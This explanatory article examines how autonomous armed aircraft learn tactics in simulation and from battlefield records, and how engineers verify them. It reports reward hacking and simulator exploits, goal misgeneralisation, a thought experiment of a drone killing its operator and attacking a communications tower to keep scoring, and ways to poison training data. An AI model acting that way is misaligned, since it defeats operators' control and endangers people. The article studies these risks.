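# Trust in and verification of tactics that autonomous armed vehicles learn in simulation

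## What are learned tactics, and which armed vehicles use them?

A learned tactic is a pattern of combat behaviour that comes from training rather than from rules written by engineers. An armed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that uses one chooses its next move with a neural network that turns sensor readings into control commands. Engineers call this mapping a policy. Training sets the numbers inside the network, which determine what the vehicle does in a fight. Most training takes place in simulators, and some uses records of past operations. Research on automated air combat goes back to the 1950s, much of it using hand-written rules or optimisation formulas. Learned tactics became widely known in 2020, when a program trained for a US military competition beat an F-16 instructor in a simulator. Most of the public evidence still concerns fighter aircraft.

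### Rules and weights

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the competition, built both programmed and learned practice opponents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the programmed ones worked. If the enemy was more than ten miles away and less than 60 degrees to one side, the program flew straight at it at full speed. A more elaborate version first identified the state of the fight and then picked a strategy. For instance, it could brake hard when an enemy closed in from behind, so that the enemy overshot.

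An engineer can trace a rule like that from the requirement ("force an overshoot when attacked from behind") to a few lines of code, and then to a test in which an enemy appears behind the aircraft and the tester checks whether the aircraft brakes. If it brakes at the wrong moment, the engineer can find the line at fault and change it.

Lockheed Martin's entry in the same competition has no such line. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was built from three specialist networks and a fourth that decides, ten times a second, which specialist flies the aircraft. Each specialist has one layer of 12,288 artificial neurons, so every quantity fed into it, such as airspeed or the enemy's heading, adds another 12,288 weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the aircraft brakes to force an overshoot,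 a great many of those weights together cause it to do so, and the same weights also affect what it does in quite different situations. An engineer can read every weight and still not find a statement of the tactic to compare with a requirement.

### How training produces a tactic

Lockheed's team used reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, adjusting it to earn more of a numerical reward. The main alternative, imitation learning, trains a policy to copy recorded decisions, usually those of human operators.

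The policy receives an observation, which in the competition's simulator contained the aircraft's own position, speed, acceleration, attitude, fuel and remaining health, and the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and health. The policy outputs an action fifty times per simulated second, setting the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. A model of F-16 flight then calculates where both aircraft go. A formula called the reward function gives each action or outcome a numerical score.

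The simulator scored aircraft on damage. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage rate fell linearly with distance, from 1 per second at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. An untrained policy almost never gets an enemy into that cone, so damage alone would give it almost no reward to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards and penalties, a practice known as reward shaping. They rewarded behaviour such as pointing at the enemy or sitting behind its tail, and penalised flying too low. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages behaviour its designers never intended.

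After the reward, Lockheed's method updates its networks using a store of up to five million past moments, drawn 256 at a time. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. Training corrects the critic against the rewards that did follow, then shifts the policy's weights towards actions with higher estimated reward. This loop repeats, and the specialists needed up to a month of training to reach their best performance.

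Written out, training looks for the policy with the largest value of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, *t* counts decisions from the start of the fight, *T* is the last one, and *r*ₜ is the reward at decision *t*. The sign Σ adds the rewards up. The 𝔼 stands for the expected value, the average over all the fights that could unfold when π is flying, since starting positions, opponents and the policy's own choices vary. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Lockheed's version adds a bonus for variety in the choice of action, which keeps the policy trying alternatives during training.)

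The discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, and so helps determine which tactics are learned. Lockheed set it at 0.99. The specialists make fifty decisions a second, so a reward one second away counts for about 60 per cent of its full value, and one ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent. This makes them extremely short-sighted. The network that selects among them decides less often, so with the same discount factor a reward ten seconds away still counts for about 37 per cent.

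A small change to the reward can produce a new tactic. One of Lockheed's specialists earned reward for pointing at the enemy from behind, the classic position of advantage, and it learned to get there. For the other two, the engineers replaced that term with one that depended only on where the nose pointed. Because these two no longer had to be behind the enemy to earn that reward, they learned to attack from every side, including head-on, although nobody had specified head-on attacks.

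A policy that trains against one opponent learns to beat that opponent, so developers use self-play, in which a policy fights copies or earlier versions of itself, and extend it into a league, a larger pool of opponents. APL's system kept a pool of frozen past agents. The newest agent fought them, meeting the stronger ones more often, until it won a set share of fights. The system then added a frozen copy of it to the pool and repeated the process. Lockheed used thirty opponents besides self-play, some of them imitations of rival teams' programs. The lead developer at Heron Systems, the small company that won the competition, is quoted in Aviation Week's *DARPA* describing a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft, and billions of simulated dogfights over about five weeks. He credited the league for the winner's ability to cope with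 any opponent it met, including the human.

### Verification, validation and trust

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. The closest thing a learned tactic has to a specification is its reward function, which defines a score to maximise but doesn't describe the behaviour that should earn it. An engineer can still write limits and check for them, but checking each part separately doesn't show that the whole system will stay within them. Lockheed had trained each of its three specialists to stay above the minimum altitude, but still had to penalise the selecting network for low flying, because switching among the specialists could take the aircraft too low.

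The same software can behave differently on different hardware. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on identical inputs and found that the outputs differed at about the sixth decimal place between types of graphics processor. These differences compounded fifty times a second and were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the surplus decimals during training. Rounding can affect a programmed controller too, but its designers can usually work out beforehand which thresholds are sensitive to it.

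Validation is a separate check of whether the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Testers can base their tests of a programmed system on its rules, with at least one test for each branch. A policy has no branches to list, so testers choose situations and opponents by judgement. Lockheed's engineers found that a specialist's performance depended on the starting position and the particular enemy. One specialist averaged 28 wins against their most aggressive test opponents and 22 against the most defensive. Such results hold for the opponents tested, which will not include a real enemy.

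For safety, trust means reliance, and it is well calibrated when an operator relies on the system as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies, and no more. Pilots judge a human wingman partly by their shared training, and after the flight they can ask why he turned left. They can do neither with a learned policy. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the US Air Force unit working out how to use autonomous wingmen, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would like to question a large language model about what the autonomy did and why (*CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*). That capability is still in development, and its explanations would also need verification, because a fluent explanation may not match the calculation that produced the maneuver. Pope and colleagues wrote that autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in service still ran on fixed rules because of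 a general lack of trust.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the competition to reduce the risk of a larger project by first testing whether a program could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. The larger project, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), would automate dogfighting and measure whether pilots trusted the result. DARPA picked eight teams for the competition, from large contractors to a four-person firm. APL supplied the simulator and the practice opponents.

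At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled to fly. (DARPA's announcement, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), dates this trial to October.) By the second, in January 2020, Air Force pilots thought they recognised something like real manoeuvres. The final took place online on 18–20 August 2020 because of the pandemic. Heron's agent beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4, then faced a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign "Banger", who flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls.

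Heron won all five fights. Its agent turned in hard at the first pass and fired its gun very accurately from the front. Banger lasted longer in the fifth fight, when he changed his approach by manoeuvring violently out of plane and taking the combat down towards the minimum altitude. This was a sensible weakness to test, because Heron's earlier agents had hit that limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but the company had trained the fault out by August.

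Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. A program that wins only 55 per cent of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of sweeping five. But Lockheed's runner-up also beat a graduate of the same course by five to nil, and the two results together make it hard to put the outcome down to luck. The stronger doubts concern the rules of the game:

- Each agent had perfect state information, meaning the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. A real fighter has to estimate where its enemy is. Heron's precise aim depended on knowing.
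- There was no gun. Damage built up for as long as the enemy sat inside the cone, so no agent had to decide when to fire. Heron's developer admitted that data for learning to pull a trigger are "really sparse".
- The simulator left out the training rules that keep aircraft 500 feet apart and restrict shots from ahead, and both sides broke those limits routinely. Banger pointed out that pilots form habits under the rules, and that the program could exploit them.
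- Banger felt none of the sustained g-forces that his manoeuvres would have caused. On the other side of the ledger, he could adapt from one fight to the next, while the event's rules barred the agents from learning.

DARPA officials acknowledged much of this, saying on the day that AI had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat (Breaking Defense, 2020). Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office responsible, called dogfighting "a closed-world problem", the kind that an algorithm learns well. DeMay and colleagues conclude that AI agents could surpass human experts. That conclusion applies to one-on-one gun fights in a simulator that reveals the enemy's exact position. The trials did establish that a few months of training can produce effective tactics that experienced pilots neither wrote nor would have flown.

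### From competition to armed aircraft

Much of what manufacturers call AI in armed vehicles involves no learned tactic. An aircraft that flies between waypoints, holds formation and turns back at a boundary may be following ordinary programmed rules. A drone that homes on a tank may use a neural network, which is learned, only to find the tank in the camera image, and then steer at it with a conventional programmed guidance formula. A company's demonstration flight over a test range also doesn't mean that a combat unit has the equipment in service.

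The clearest disclosed case on an uncrewed combat jet is the MQ-20 Avenger, which General Atomics owns and uses as a test aircraft. On 12 September 2022, an agent trained by reinforcement learning flew it for about half an hour, according to Shephard Media's *General Atomics claims fully autonomous AI-piloted flight with Avenger MQ-20A*. The jet was part of a swarm whose other members were partly simulated, and the agent changed course during the flight to give chase or take avoiding action. Shephard Media's *General Atomics achieves AI flight milestone with Avenger UAV* describes another trial, in which the company retrained its AI pilots and sent the new versions to the aircraft by satellite link while it was in the air. Both accounts come from the manufacturer and describe demonstrations.

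Later Avenger flights came closer to combat, but it is harder to tell whether they used learned tactics. In June 2025 the jet made a simulated air-to-air kill using Hivemind, autonomy software from the US company Shield AI, and in January 2026 General Atomics announced a live engagement against a crewed aircraft, as European Security & Defence (2026) reported. General Atomics identified the software on the second flight only as the latest "government reference autonomy software", a term that covers both learned and programmed behaviour.

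Hivemind can be traced to Heron Systems, the AlphaDogfight winner, which Shield AI bought. Janes dates the purchase to 2020, but a company interview with S&P Global places it after another purchase that it dates to 2021. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an Air Force Research Laboratory announcement about the X-62A, also lists Shield AI among the industry partners of ACE. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that has flown with learned agents in control. None of this shows how much of today's Hivemind is learned. The Hivemind name also covers the software of Nova, a small quadcopter that the company says special forces have used in combat since 2018. Nova's software finds a way through buildings without satellite navigation, which is a different skill from fighting.

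### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The question of method matters most for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly beside crewed fighters. The two designs furthest along are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, and Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A is also a contender. The Air Force divides the software in each aircraft into flight autonomy, which keeps it stable and safe, and mission autonomy, which tells it what to do and which the service treats as the pilot. If a CCA uses learned tactics, they would be mainly in the mission software.

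Several companies supply that layer. In February 2026 Sidekick, from Collins Aerospace, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground gave it commands. Later that month Hivemind flew the YFQ-44A, which switched mid-flight to Anduril's own Lattice. Jensen compared the early testing to that of a student pilot, checking whether the aircraft can stay in its space and avoid other aircraft. In *Beyond the Airframe*, Ben Bradley of Shield AI (2026) makes the larger claim that mission autonomy is an AI pilot that makes tactical decisions in real time and adapts when the data link fails. Neither he nor the magazine's long account of the three products specifies whether those decisions come from a trained policy, rules, or a mixture.

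In July 2026 a YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile, launching an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, that the missile was inert. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) describes it as live and adds that the Lattice software found the target and computed the intercept. The Air Force's release, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), doesn't mention any software by name. It says the aircraft carried out the firing sequence on its own "within pilot-defined parameters" and that the decision to release a weapon is reserved for a human operator. In November a YFQ-42A fired a missile from its internal bay, also at a digital target, as Stassis (2026) reported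 in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

The two shots are good evidence that the airframe, data link and missile work together. They provide very little evidence about learned tactics, because a programmed sequence could have produced the same shots and the Air Force has not said whether the tactics it used were learned or programmed.

Fielding is nevertheless getting close. The Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft in June 2026, and Shield AI has one for Hivemind. OODA Loop's *US Air Force deploys Hivemind software to enable autonomous multi-aircraft combat* describes the Hivemind contract, though its headline is greatly exaggerated. The Air Force plans to buy at least 500 aircraft of the first batch by 2032, according to UA.News' *US Vengeance drone fires AIM-120 from internal bay for first time*. Both types were still in testing at the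 start of December 2026, and a large exercise, Emerald Flag, was due that month.

### Europe, China, boats and ground vehicles

In Europe the most advanced public example is a crewed fighter, Saab's Gripen E, which flew in 2025 with an AI agent from the German company Helsing choosing its manoeuvres. Helsing has since unveiled an uncrewed combat jet, the CA-1 Europa. Chinese state media reported in 2021 that air force pilots were losing simulated fights to an AI opponent. That software ran in a training device on the ground. According to Military Times, former US Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said in July 2026 that China is also working on autonomous combat aircraft, and that they could soon fight American ones. He did not say how the Chinese aircraft choose their tactics.

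The best-known armed boats and ground vehicles rely much more on people. Operators use a camera feed and a satellite link to steer Ukraine's Magura V5 attack boats, which have sunk Russian warships in the Black Sea. The Estonian THeMIS, a tracked carrier that can mount a machine gun, drives by remote control or follows waypoints. When such vehicles carry neural networks, they usually use them to recognize objects or find a drivable path.

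Part of the reason is probably that air combat is easier to simulate. A computer can replay a fight between two aircraft in an empty sky billions of times, using an openly available flight model that engineers accept as accurate. Waves, mud, walls and bystanders are much harder to model, and a policy can practise only in conditions that its simulator includes.

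## What can a vehicle learn wrongly from simulators and past operations?

Even in conditions that a simulator covers, training can produce a tactic that the vehicle's designers would reject. Training only raises a score, and a policy can raise it in ways nobody anticipated. The policy can also learn a habit that works in every practice fight but fails in a real one. Developers who train on records of real operations depend less on a simulator, but the records have gaps, and an enemy can tamper with them.

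### A reward that leaves something out

Take a dogfighting policy whose reward has three terms (the numbers here are invented). A kill earns 1, losing the aircraft costs 1, and coming closer to another aircraft than the minimum separation costs 0.1. Training has come across two tactics:

| Tactic | Kills | Losses | Breaches of separation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 90% | 5% | 60% | 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.79 |
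| Cautious | 80% | 5% | none | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 |

Training prefers the aggressive tactic, so the policy ends up breaking the separation rule in six fights out of ten. The engineers didn't forget the rule. They put a price on it, and at 0.1 per breach they had agreed to accept ten breaches for one kill, probably without noticing. With a penalty of *p*, the aggressive tactic scores 0.85 − 0.6*p*, which drops below 0.75 once *p* exceeds about 0.17. But the engineers can calculate that threshold only when they know how often each tactic kills and breaches, and they find that out from training. (Real aircraft are not immune: learned agents flying the X-62A made over-aggressive approaches for gun shots.)

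Imposing a huge penalty for breaching the limit from the start of training is risky. An untrained policy constantly breaches the limit by accident, so it can learn to stay away from the enemy before it has learned to fight.

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, and the Swiss defence procurement agency met a version of this trade-off with friendly fire. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they trained simulated aircraft to fight two against two. An aircraft earned between 1 and 2 points for killing an enemy and lost 2 for shooting down a friend. When the researchers added a 2-point penalty for the friendly aircraft that had been hit, friendly kills fell but draws rose, which they read as a sign of caution. They kept the original reward because accepting some friendly fire gave better combat results.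 That choice is defensible in a study of simulated tactics, but in an armed vehicle, setting the reward would mean deciding how many of one's own side to risk for a victory, and few people outside the engineering team would ever see the number chosen.

The same reward formula appears to contain an error. The researchers wanted to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but the formula as printed gives a larger reward for a kill the more ammunition the aircraft has already used. This may be only a misprint, but if it isn't, the training rewarded agents for wasting shots.

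The team also trained aircraft to escape. The basic reward had only penalties: 2 points for being destroyed, 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for leaving the permitted area. A variant added 0.1 for every time step spent more than 13 km from the enemy and subtracted 0.1 for every step within 6 km. Aircraft trained with the variant survived for slightly less time than those trained with the basic reward. The researchers attribute this to the size of the long-range bonus, because 20 steps at long range cancel out the penalty for being destroyed and a practice fight could last 300 steps.

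The discount factor of 0.95 probably matters too. At that value, a penalty of 2 that is sixty steps away counts for about 0.09, less than the bonus for a single step. Another variant rewarded distance only when the aircraft was also flying fast, and the aircraft then left the permitted area more often.

The most famous story about a faulty military reward is a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles. The drone lost points when its operator forbade a strike, so it killed the operator. When the trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using. News outlets reported this as a test. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that the story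 was a thought experiment from outside the military which the Air Force had never run. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

A reward with that gap could in principle produce that behaviour, but only in a simulator that allows it. The drone can learn by trial and error to attack the operator only if the simulated operator has a position, the drone's weapon can hit that position, and the drone can keep earning points after the operator dies. A designer can remove the last condition by requiring fresh approval for every strike. The story illustrates a real kind of mistake, but it is not evidence of how any actual drone behaves.

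### Errors in the simulator

The 90 per cent kill rate in the invented example came from a simulator. If the simulated gun is slightly too accurate and the real rate is 85 per cent, the aggressive tactic is actually worth 0.74 and the cautious one is better. Training would then select the wrong tactic because of an error of five percentage points, even if the reward expressed the designers' wishes exactly. Such errors tend not to cancel out, because training tries an enormous number of behaviours and keeps the high scorers, which favours behaviours the simulator overrates.

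In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. Some players learned tactics the researchers had not planned. Some hiders exploited the way the simulator calculated contact between objects to force ramps out of the play area, which left the seekers with nothing to climb. Some seekers learned that running a ramp into a wall at the right angle would launch them into the air.

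Anybody watching those games can see that the physics is wrong. Errors in a combat simulator can be much harder to spot. If a simulated fighter relies on turning 5 per cent faster than the real airframe can, it just looks well flown.

Some simplifications are large enough to shape the whole tactic. In the simulator that Selmonaj and colleagues built, the aircraft stay at one altitude, and the gun has a fixed probability of destroying any target inside its firing cone. That probability is 70 per cent out to 2 km for one type of aircraft and 85 per cent out to 4.5 km for the other, which is nearly five times the 3,000 feet that the AlphaDogfight rules allowed. Moving closer to a target already in the cone doesn't improve the shot, so training there gives a policy no reason to do it.

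The researchers built that simulator to explore scenarios cheaply, and it may serve well enough for that. The group's later and more realistic work, *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), describes agents that fly F-16s in three dimensions on JSBSim, an open-source flight model, and then move into a commercial simulator that defence organisations use for tactical exercises. Running the agents in a second simulator is a useful check because a trick that depends on one program's errors may fail in the other, but it can't catch an error that both programs share.

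### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct and the simulator is accurate, if some simpler goal earned the same reward throughout training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately caused an agent to learn the wrong goal in CoinRun, a platform game with varied, computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still moved right very skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level because it had learned to go right.

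Two other agents went wrong in different ways. One trained in mazes where the reward was a yellow line. When researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered. The other was rewarded only for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys, including those it had no use for, before opening the remaining chests.

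To separate this fault from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes in the new situation. One is that the policy is an agent pursuing some reward, which gives the path a probability *p*ₐgₜ(τ). The other is that it is a mere device with no goal, which gives the path a probability *p*_dev(τ). They speak of goal misgeneralisation when the policy earns little of the intended reward and yet

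$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$$

holds on average over the paths it takes. They calculated these probabilities explicitly in a small grid world. For the larger games they inferred the goal from what the agents did, which leaves some room for doubt. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, for instance, although further experiments favoured the simpler account that it had learned to move right.

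These were arcade games, but combat training can easily contain the same ambiguity. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, the only other aircraft was always the enemy, so "get behind the enemy" and "get behind whatever is there" earned identical rewards. No one could have determined from fights in that simulator which of the two a policy had learned. With an airliner in the area, a policy that had learned the second could maneuver behind the airliner instead of the enemy.

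More variety in training can help a policy learn the right goal if it varies the features that the policy might mistake for that goal. CoinRun's levels already varied a lot, which made the agents skilful, but they still learned the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. That change is easy to make once somebody suspects that the coin's position matters, but the designers of a combat simulator have to guess which of the many constant features of their simulated fights a policy might have mistaken for the goal.

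More accurate physics in the simulator won't necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a policy that acts incompetently in a new situation from one that competently pursues a goal nobody intended. A better model of the world makes the first failure rarer, but it can make the second worse because the policy plans more skilfully towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this second failure for any method of learning, not just trial and error, so it can also affect a policy trained on records of human operators.

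### Opponents that are too familiar

Self-play supplies unlimited opponents, but they all come from the same training run. If tactic A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that fights only its latest version can cycle through all three indefinitely, beating its last opponent each time without getting better overall. Selmonaj and colleagues cite this cyclic overfitting as a reason for league play. A league breaks the cycle, but it still contains only tactics that somebody programmed or that training has already produced.

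They trained aircraft two against two, then tested teams of up to five against five. The share of wins held steady or rose slightly, although the enemy carried more ammunition. This is encouraging because the policy still worked with more aircraft than it was trained with. However, the enemy in those tests was the previous version of the same policy.

The F-16 agents have a similar limitation. They won 80 per cent of their ten-against-ten fights, but the enemy used the same three trained behaviours (attack, engage and defend) and chose among them at random, with fixed odds of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Selmonaj and colleagues give no score against human pilots. People can join the fights from a simulator cockpit, though, and the researchers plan to record such fights and use them for training. Developers can also train opponents specifically to find a policy's weaknesses.

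### Several vehicles at once

When several policies share a space, each one's behavior is part of the environment the others face. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, but gave no reward for touching objects. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps beforehand. The seekers then used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode it to the shelter, which worked because the simulator allowed a player to move a box while standing on it and holding it. Finally, the hiders learned to lock the boxes too.

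No designer specified this emergent behaviour, and each tactic arose in response to the other side's last one. A test of one player alone would not have revealed the sequence, and a test of one armed drone alone would not reveal a similar one.

Rewards meant to encourage cooperation can also go wrong. Selmonaj and colleagues gave each aircraft half of its teammates' rewards on top of its own, and this did worst of the three reward schemes they compared. The more agile type of aircraft, which carried rockets, collected more reward in training, while the other type fell behind. The researchers suspect that the shared reward produced "lazy agents". An aircraft that is rewarded for its partner's kills gets a poor signal about whether its own actions helped.

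Their simulated teams also had a commander, a network that ordered each aircraft to attack or flee. In three-against-three fights, a commander that could see the two nearest enemies won 64 per cent of the time, while an otherwise identical commander that could see all three won 48 per cent. The researchers suggest that the smaller task was easier to learn.

They also tried a small bonus for sensible orders. When the commander handled each aircraft separately and saw three enemies, the bonus lowered the share of attack orders from 91 to 85 per cent. When one network commanded all the aircraft together, the same bonus raised the share from 85 to 94 per cent. These are single results from a simplified simulator, and the exact figures may not mean much. Still, an engineer would have struggled to predict the direction of these changes from the design.

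### Copying recorded decisions

A developer who doubts the simulator can train the vehicle on records of what human operators did. This method, imitation learning, needs data that pairs what the operator saw at each moment with what they did next. The developer doesn't have to write a reward function, but the policy learns the operators' bad habits along with their good ones.

Good operators mostly stay in situations they can handle, so their records contain few examples of anything else. When a policy trained to copy those records makes a small mistake, it puts the vehicle in a slightly unusual situation, where it has fewer examples to copy and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the vehicle even further from the situations in the records.

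Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations that the expert's own behaviour leads to, let *T* be the number of steps, and let each step cost at most 1 if it goes badly. The chance of making at least one mistake in *T* steps is at most *T*ε. In the worst case everything goes wrong from then on, which costs at most *T*. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

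$$T\varepsilon \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1 and the worst cost is 100, so the bound is 10.

In the remedy that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the policy drives while an expert indicates what the right action would have been at each moment. The developers add these corrections to the training data and train again, so the policy learns to recover from its own mistakes. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with an added penalty of no more than 1, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps, to about ε*T*, or 0.1 in the example. Here ε refers to errors in the situations that the policy itself gets into.

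Both figures are worst cases, and a vehicle that tends to drift back on course will do much better. But the difference between them matters more as operations get longer. The AlphaDogfight agents made fifty decisions a second, so 100 steps last two seconds and a three-minute fight has 9,000 steps. For a fight that long, the second bound is 9, while the first is 81,000, which guarantees nothing because it is higher than the worst possible cost.

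A pilot can correct the policy as it runs in a simulator, but nobody can do this with a recording of past combat, because the recorded operator never faced the situation that the policy's mistake would have created. A developer who has only recordings therefore gets the weaker guarantee.

### What Ukraine's battlefield data contains

Ukraine has the most prominent programme for training military AI on records of real fighting. According to Gizmodo's *Ukraine is using millions of hours of drone footage to train AI*, the OCHI system was built to show video from nearby drone crews on one screen, and the group running it realised only later that its 2 million hours of footage could train AI. In January 2026, Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a plan to share such data with allies. The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage* mentions systematically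 logged combat statistics as well as video.

Developers now have two main ways to get Ukrainian battlefield data. One is Avengers Labs, a defence ministry platform with 5 million frames in which annotators have marked tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the software that Ukrainian forces use to manage the battle, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The other is the Brave1 Dataroom, which the US company Palantir helped to create. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, describes it as a secure environment for training and checking algorithms. It offers ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to the Dataroom, according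 to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

Foreign access to Ukraine's battlefield data has grown quickly. The Ukrainian government approved rules for it in March 2026. Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April and signed one with Britain on 24 August (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). By late September Britain was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The first British projects have little to do with tactics. Janes lists one that turns fibre-optic cables into sensors and another that develops low-power chips for uncrewed systems. A US company, Enabled Intelligence, plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine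 conflict drone footage' to be used*).

So far the main use is recognition. A detector trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, the ministry claims, finds 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate with that figure. It is also unclear how anyone could count "all" targets, since the total would omit any that neither people nor software noticed.

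The ministry describes two common uses on board drones. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own course on the final approach. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Developers also use the Dataroom's images to train interceptors that chase attack drones.

Published uses of data from past operations are overwhelmingly about seeing targets and homing in on them, neither of which requires a learned tactic. An annotated frame teaches a network to recognize a tank, but imitation learning needs a record of which way the operator steered on seeing it, and the frame doesn't include that. The raw material for learning tactics may still exist, since Military Times describes databases that cover unit formations and targeting techniques over tens of thousands of missions.

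### What the records leave out

Anyone who does train tactics on such an archive will have to account for missing failures. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 100 drones attack by flying low along a road. Jamming or gunfire stops 60 of them early, and their recordings break off. Of the 40 complete recordings, 36 end in a hit. A policy trained only on the complete recordings would copy a tactic that seems to work 90 per cent of the time, when its real success rate is 36 per cent. Ukraine does learn from failed missions, according to Dnes.bg's *Украйна се превърна в най-голямата лаборатория за военен изкуствен интелект*, because they show how jamming, camouflage, weather or air defences beat the drone. That helps only where enough of the recording survives to work out the cause.

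Records often omit the reasons for a decision too. An operator may break off an attack and turn back because of a radio order, a low battery or a report of civilians nearby. If the record contains only video and steering commands, the network can only connect the turn with something in the picture, such as a type of roof, and may then turn away from similar roofs for no reason. Livingstone reports that Ukraine anonymises the data to protect its soldiers. This is necessary, but depending on what the ministry removes, it could also remove context that explained a decision.

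Enemy behavior also changes over time. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI* reports that the footage includes soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving to avoid drones. Those people were reacting to the drones in use at the time. A policy that learns to anticipate the swerve gives drivers a reason to react differently, and the archive won't contain the new reaction until a few drones have been lost to it. Frequent updates shorten this lag. Military Times reported in March that the datasets were updated almost in real time, but according to Livingstone's September account, the ministry releases data after a delay, so partners may be training on footage from an earlier stage of the war.

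An enemy can also try to corrupt the data, which engineers call poisoning. One way is to gain access to the files. To guard against this, Ukraine rejects companies whose owners or managers have ties to Russia, and partners work inside a secure system that doesn't let them download the dataset. A deputy defence minister told Military Times that the platform follows US security standards and that large accounting firms audit it every year.

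These measures don't stop false information that arrives through the camera. People label the images by hand, according to Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, so a dummy tank that fools the labeller enters the dataset as a tank. An enemy could also park ordinary trucks under an unusual kind of netting until detectors learn to associate the netting with trucks, then move the netting over missile launchers.

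These attacks are possible, but none is known to have happened. A small one would be hard to find in such a large archive. If somebody falsified 5,000 of the 5 million frames, or 0.1 per cent, a reviewer who checked 1,000 frames at random would come across only one falsified frame on average.

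## Does behaviour learned in simulation carry over to the real vehicle?

Policies trained in simulators have flown real aircraft, including fighter jets, much as their developers expected. In the publicly reported tests, a person was ready to take over, and the opponent was a friendly aircraft, a target drone or a simulated missile. How the same policies would perform against a real enemy is still largely unknown.

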